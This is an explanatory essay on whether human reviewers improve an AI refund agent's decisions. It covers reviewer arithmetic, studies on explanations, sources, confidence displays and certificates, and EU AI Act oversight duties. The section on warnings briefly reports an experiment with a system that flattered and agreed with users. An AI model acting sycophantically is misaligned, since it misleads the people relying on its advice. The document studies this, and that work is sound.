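Suppose the agent attaches a recommendation to pay or refuse to each difficult request it passes to the staff, and 90 of 100 recommendations are right. A clerk reviews them all, corrects 6 of the 10 errors and wrongly overturns 9 of the 90 right ones. The number of right decisions is

90 + 6 − 9 = 87

The clerk caught most of the errors, but the shop would have made fewer wrong decisions by accepting every recommendation. At 2,000 such requests a month, the clerk's review adds 60 wrong decisions.

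To improve on 90, the clerk has to correct more errors than they introduce, which means more than half of their overrides must be right. Here, only 6 of 15 were.

The same clerk, who catches 60 per cent of errors and overturns 10 per cent of right recommendations, would raise a weaker system's accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent. The two effects cancel out when the system is right about 86 per cent of the time. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, a clerk who catches 60 per cent of its errors must overturn fewer than one in 165 of its right recommendations to improve accuracy. A review that once raised accuracy can therefore lower it after the system improves.

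These counts don't show how serious each mistake is. If each of the six corrected errors would have cost the shop $200 and each of the nine new ones costs $40, the review saves $840 even though it lowers accuracy.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar loss. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. Their final judgements were right about 64 per cent of the time, 11 percentage points less than if they had accepted all the advice.

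*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. An update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. In the update, the shortfall against the better performer was 0.35 standard deviations, although only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed that comparison.

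An experiment described in the 2024 analysis suggests that reviewers help when they are better at the task than the AI. The AI was 73 per cent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. On the hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 with the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone. On the birds, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. At the shop, a clerk who can phone the courier is much more likely to help than one who only rereads what the agent has read.

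### What to show for each criterion

Clerks and customers need different information because a clerk can change a decision, whereas a customer can only accept or contest it.

| Criterion | For the clerk | For the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Past success on similar requests, with the number of cases; calibrated confidence in this recommendation | How often staff find the agent's decisions wrong |
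| Safety | The agent's limits; known hazards, such as parcels wrongly marked "returned"; how to pause the agent | Which requests the agent can't decide; how to reach a person |
| Trustworthiness | Date, version and result of the latest test; the scope of any certificate | A one-sentence test summary; how to complain and when to expect an answer |

Past success has to come from similar cases to be a useful guide, because the agent may fail much more often on damaged goods than on requests in general. The number of cases also matters, because if the agent succeeds on nine of ten similar requests, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate still runs from 56 to nearly 100 per cent.

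People may not rely on a system even after seeing a relevant accuracy figure. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. After seeing the AI's answers, participants got only 49.8 per cent right. Those who were more confident in their own first answer were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed.

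Safety information is useful only to someone who can act on it. A clerk who notices three refunds for the same parcel needs both the authority and a button to pause the agent. For customers, the complaint route is probably the most valuable item in the table, because they can use it even if they can't interpret a failure rate.

### Explanations and sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations and links to sources help people spot wrong answers. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each participant saw some answers alone, some with an explanation, some with three links, and some with both.

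| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants accepted so many wrong answers partly because the study used questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, but these sources were real and mostly accurate, and not every chatbot's links are.

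The best display depends on how accurate the system is. When Theta was right half the time, people did best with sources alone, scoring 52.6 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent with both sources and explanations. If they behaved the same way with a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would score 74 per cent with both and 69 per cent with sources alone. Explanations make people agree with the system more often, and most of that extra agreement would then be with right answers.

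This is probably why explanations helped in the used-car experiment. They raised the odds of a right decision by about 16 per cent, but Mishra and colleagues found no sign that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong. The researchers also showed participants separate assessments based on the photographs and the specifications. Participants followed the advice more when the two agreed, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. When the two disagreed, the display didn't change what participants did. Agreement might be a useful sign in a real system, but the shop would have to check this before displaying it.

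Earlier work had cast doubt on transparency as a remedy. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some saw how the model weighed each feature of the apartment, and others saw only the prediction. Those who saw the weights were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

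People do use some clues, such as contradictions, to decide whether to rely on an answer. Three of Theta's wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Agreement with wrong answers was 69.7 per cent when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it didn't. Because most people still accepted the answers with contradictory explanations, Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find contradictions and highlight them.

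Reviewers may do better with the original evidence than with the model's account of it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three aids for checking data that an AI has extracted from documents: the full text, the relevant passages, and an explanation by a language model. People with the explanation worked quickly but were less likely to detect errors. The refund clerk's screen should therefore show the photograph and the order record first. The agent's explanation, which may not be faithful, can go behind a button.

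### Displays of confidence

A model's internal confidence often helps separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but users may never see it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured this gap with 301 participants and three models that are now old. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. On the discrimination score, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 and the participants' estimates about 0.60. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong.

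The wording of the explanation could narrow the gap. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", then selected the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right, and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

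However, participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected the model's answer, their replacement was right 33 per cent of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39 per cent of those questions. People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing a better one. If the refund agent gives a calibrated confidence of 70 per cent that a claim is valid, a clerk with no other information should still pay. The clerk can use the confidence figure to decide which claims to check by phoning the courier.

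Calibration alone isn't enough to help users decide when to rely on the system, because confidence can match the average success rate without showing which answers are wrong. If confidence is also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, withholding doubtful answers means losing many right ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model has to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent.

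Showing users more detail about a model's uncertainty can make them agree with it more or check its answers less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on each uncertain word. No display significantly changed participants' accuracy, which ranged from 62 to 66 per cent. Word shading raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent. People who saw a score for each step opened the supplied links for 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent in the group shown no uncertainty information. They may have felt that the answers had already been checked.

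People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had double-checked the answer. The shop could avoid this ambiguity by writing "staff agreed with 88 of the last 100 recommendations like this one".

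### Warnings and certificates

Warnings can lower people's opinion of an AI system without much reducing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a system that tended to flatter them and agree with them. Labels disclosing this tendency slightly reduced people's trust in the system and their stated likelihood of returning to it, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed them. A label saying only that the system was AI made no detectable difference. These results are consistent with Guide 51, which ranks warnings low.

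*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested certificates in an online experiment with 520 people. Participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to invest through a bank's adviser. The adviser was an AI without any assurance, an AI with a certificate from the German inspection organisation TÜV, an AI with a mathematical proof of correct functioning, or a certified human.

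| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically proved | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences between the three AI advisers were small enough to be due to chance. Participants had read that the certificate covered standards and processes and did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, so those who took this seriously had little reason to expect better investments from the certified adviser. Ignoring the proof is harder to justify, although few people know what such a proof involves, and no real money was at stake.

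The researchers then told half the participants that the adviser had gained 10 per cent a year and the other half that it had lost 3 per cent. On average, participants rated its dependability 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, even though the text partly attributed the result to market conditions. People may also read too much into a correct refund. One correct refund hardly distinguishes an agent that is right 99.5 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent of the time, because either would probably have produced it.

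Other findings on labels are mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI raised users' trust and another suggesting that labels matter most for moderately trustworthy systems. A good label would raise trust in a good agent and lower it in a bad one, so higher trust in general is the wrong goal. An experiment can show whether a label has both effects only if it includes both kinds of agent.

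### What people say and what they do

Warren and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,000 US users of AI chatbots. Of these, 94.7 per cent said they checked responses some of the time, while only 14 people said they always did and 39 said they never did. About 95 per cent were at least somewhat confident that they could judge a response's accuracy.

In experiments, people often don't open the sources they are given. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never opened one, although each received four answers with links. When Theta was wrong, people got the question right 37 per cent of the time if they opened a source and 24 per cent if they didn't. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of several chatbots clicked on references at most about 12 per cent of the time but remained satisfied with the answers. In *Beliefs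 and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot and found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy without making people feel a need to check them.

The survey and the experiments don't strictly contradict each other. "Some of the time" could mean once a month, people can check without clicking a link, and a trivia question matters less than a medical one. People also click more when they are being watched. In an earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people described their thoughts aloud to a researcher, and the rate of source clicking was 64 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in the online experiment.

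Questionnaires can also miss changes in reliance. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who received explanations reported relying on the AI about as much as people who received none. Kim and colleagues found that explanations clearly changed behaviour. Their tasks were different, but the shop should still count how often its clerks accept, check and overturn the agent's output instead of asking them how much they trust it.

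### Whether users can judge for themselves

The case for leaving the judgement to assessors is that ordinary users often can't tell good output from bad. In another experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Participants rated the accuracy of right answers at an average of 3.78 on a five-point scale, and wrong ones at 3.63. One of the wrong answers put the highest daily dose of a blood-pressure drug at 7,400 milligrams, about three times the figure in the right answer. Displaying confidence or sources had only small effects on trust, and these disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

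*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification between legal requirements and buyers, to give buyers a signal they can use while regulation catches up. It concedes that certification may change little if buyers don't care about it. The robo-advisor experiment supports that worry for consumers. Tausch and colleagues think professional buyers, who have the time and expertise to understand what a proof or certificate covers, might respond differently.

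However, assessors don't see individual cases. An auditor can establish that the agent fails on 0.2 per cent of requests, but only the customer knows that a previous tenant made the earlier damage claim. Some people also handle AI advice well. In the question-answering teams studied in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI misled people only 1.7 per cent of the time when they had started with the right answer, and they failed to adopt its help in 3.9 per cent of the cases where it could have corrected them. The best teams at answering questions were not the best at using AI, so a shop can't assume that its most knowledgeable clerk will be its best reviewer.

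The two kinds of judgement can complement each other. Assessors should estimate how often the agent fails, since that takes thousands of cases, and users should supply and check facts about their own case. This division fits the evidence in *AutoAnalysis*, where combinations in which people and AI did different parts of a task tended to perform better. That comparison is exploratory, and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

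For example, the shop could ask the clerk only whether the carton in the photograph is damaged and use the points table for the rest. The clerk should answer before seeing the agent's reading of the photograph. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) cites evidence that requiring people to decide before they see the AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. Answering first takes longer, so the shop might reserve it for expensive claims.

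### Duties under the AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the arrangements for human oversight. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the Act's other high-risk rules, these duties don't apply yet.

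The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, not to the job applicant or borrower whose case it helps decide. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, Article 86 gives those people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Article 50 requires providers of any AI system that interacts directly with people, high-risk or not, to make sure those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious.

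The Act doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch. A company could write good instructions, train its staff and install a stop button, and its reviewers could still lower accuracy from 90 to 87 per cent.

### Testing the review screen

To find out whether its own reviewers help, the shop can give them past requests with known answers, some paired with deliberately wrong recommendations. It should run the trial with and without each proposed display, and record separately how many wrong recommendations they correct and how many right ones they overturn.

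The share of planted errors can distort the trial's result. Suppose 100 of 400 recommendations are wrong, and the clerks correct 60 of them but overturn 30 of the 300 right ones. Review then raises accuracy from 75 to 82.5 per cent. The clerk who turned 90 right decisions into 87 had the same two rates, catching 60 per cent of errors and overturning 10 per cent of right recommendations. The shop therefore has to apply these rates to the agent's real accuracy before deciding whether to keep the review. Clerks may also check more carefully when a quarter of the recommendations are wrong than they do on an ordinary day, so accuracy in daily use could fall below 87 per cent.
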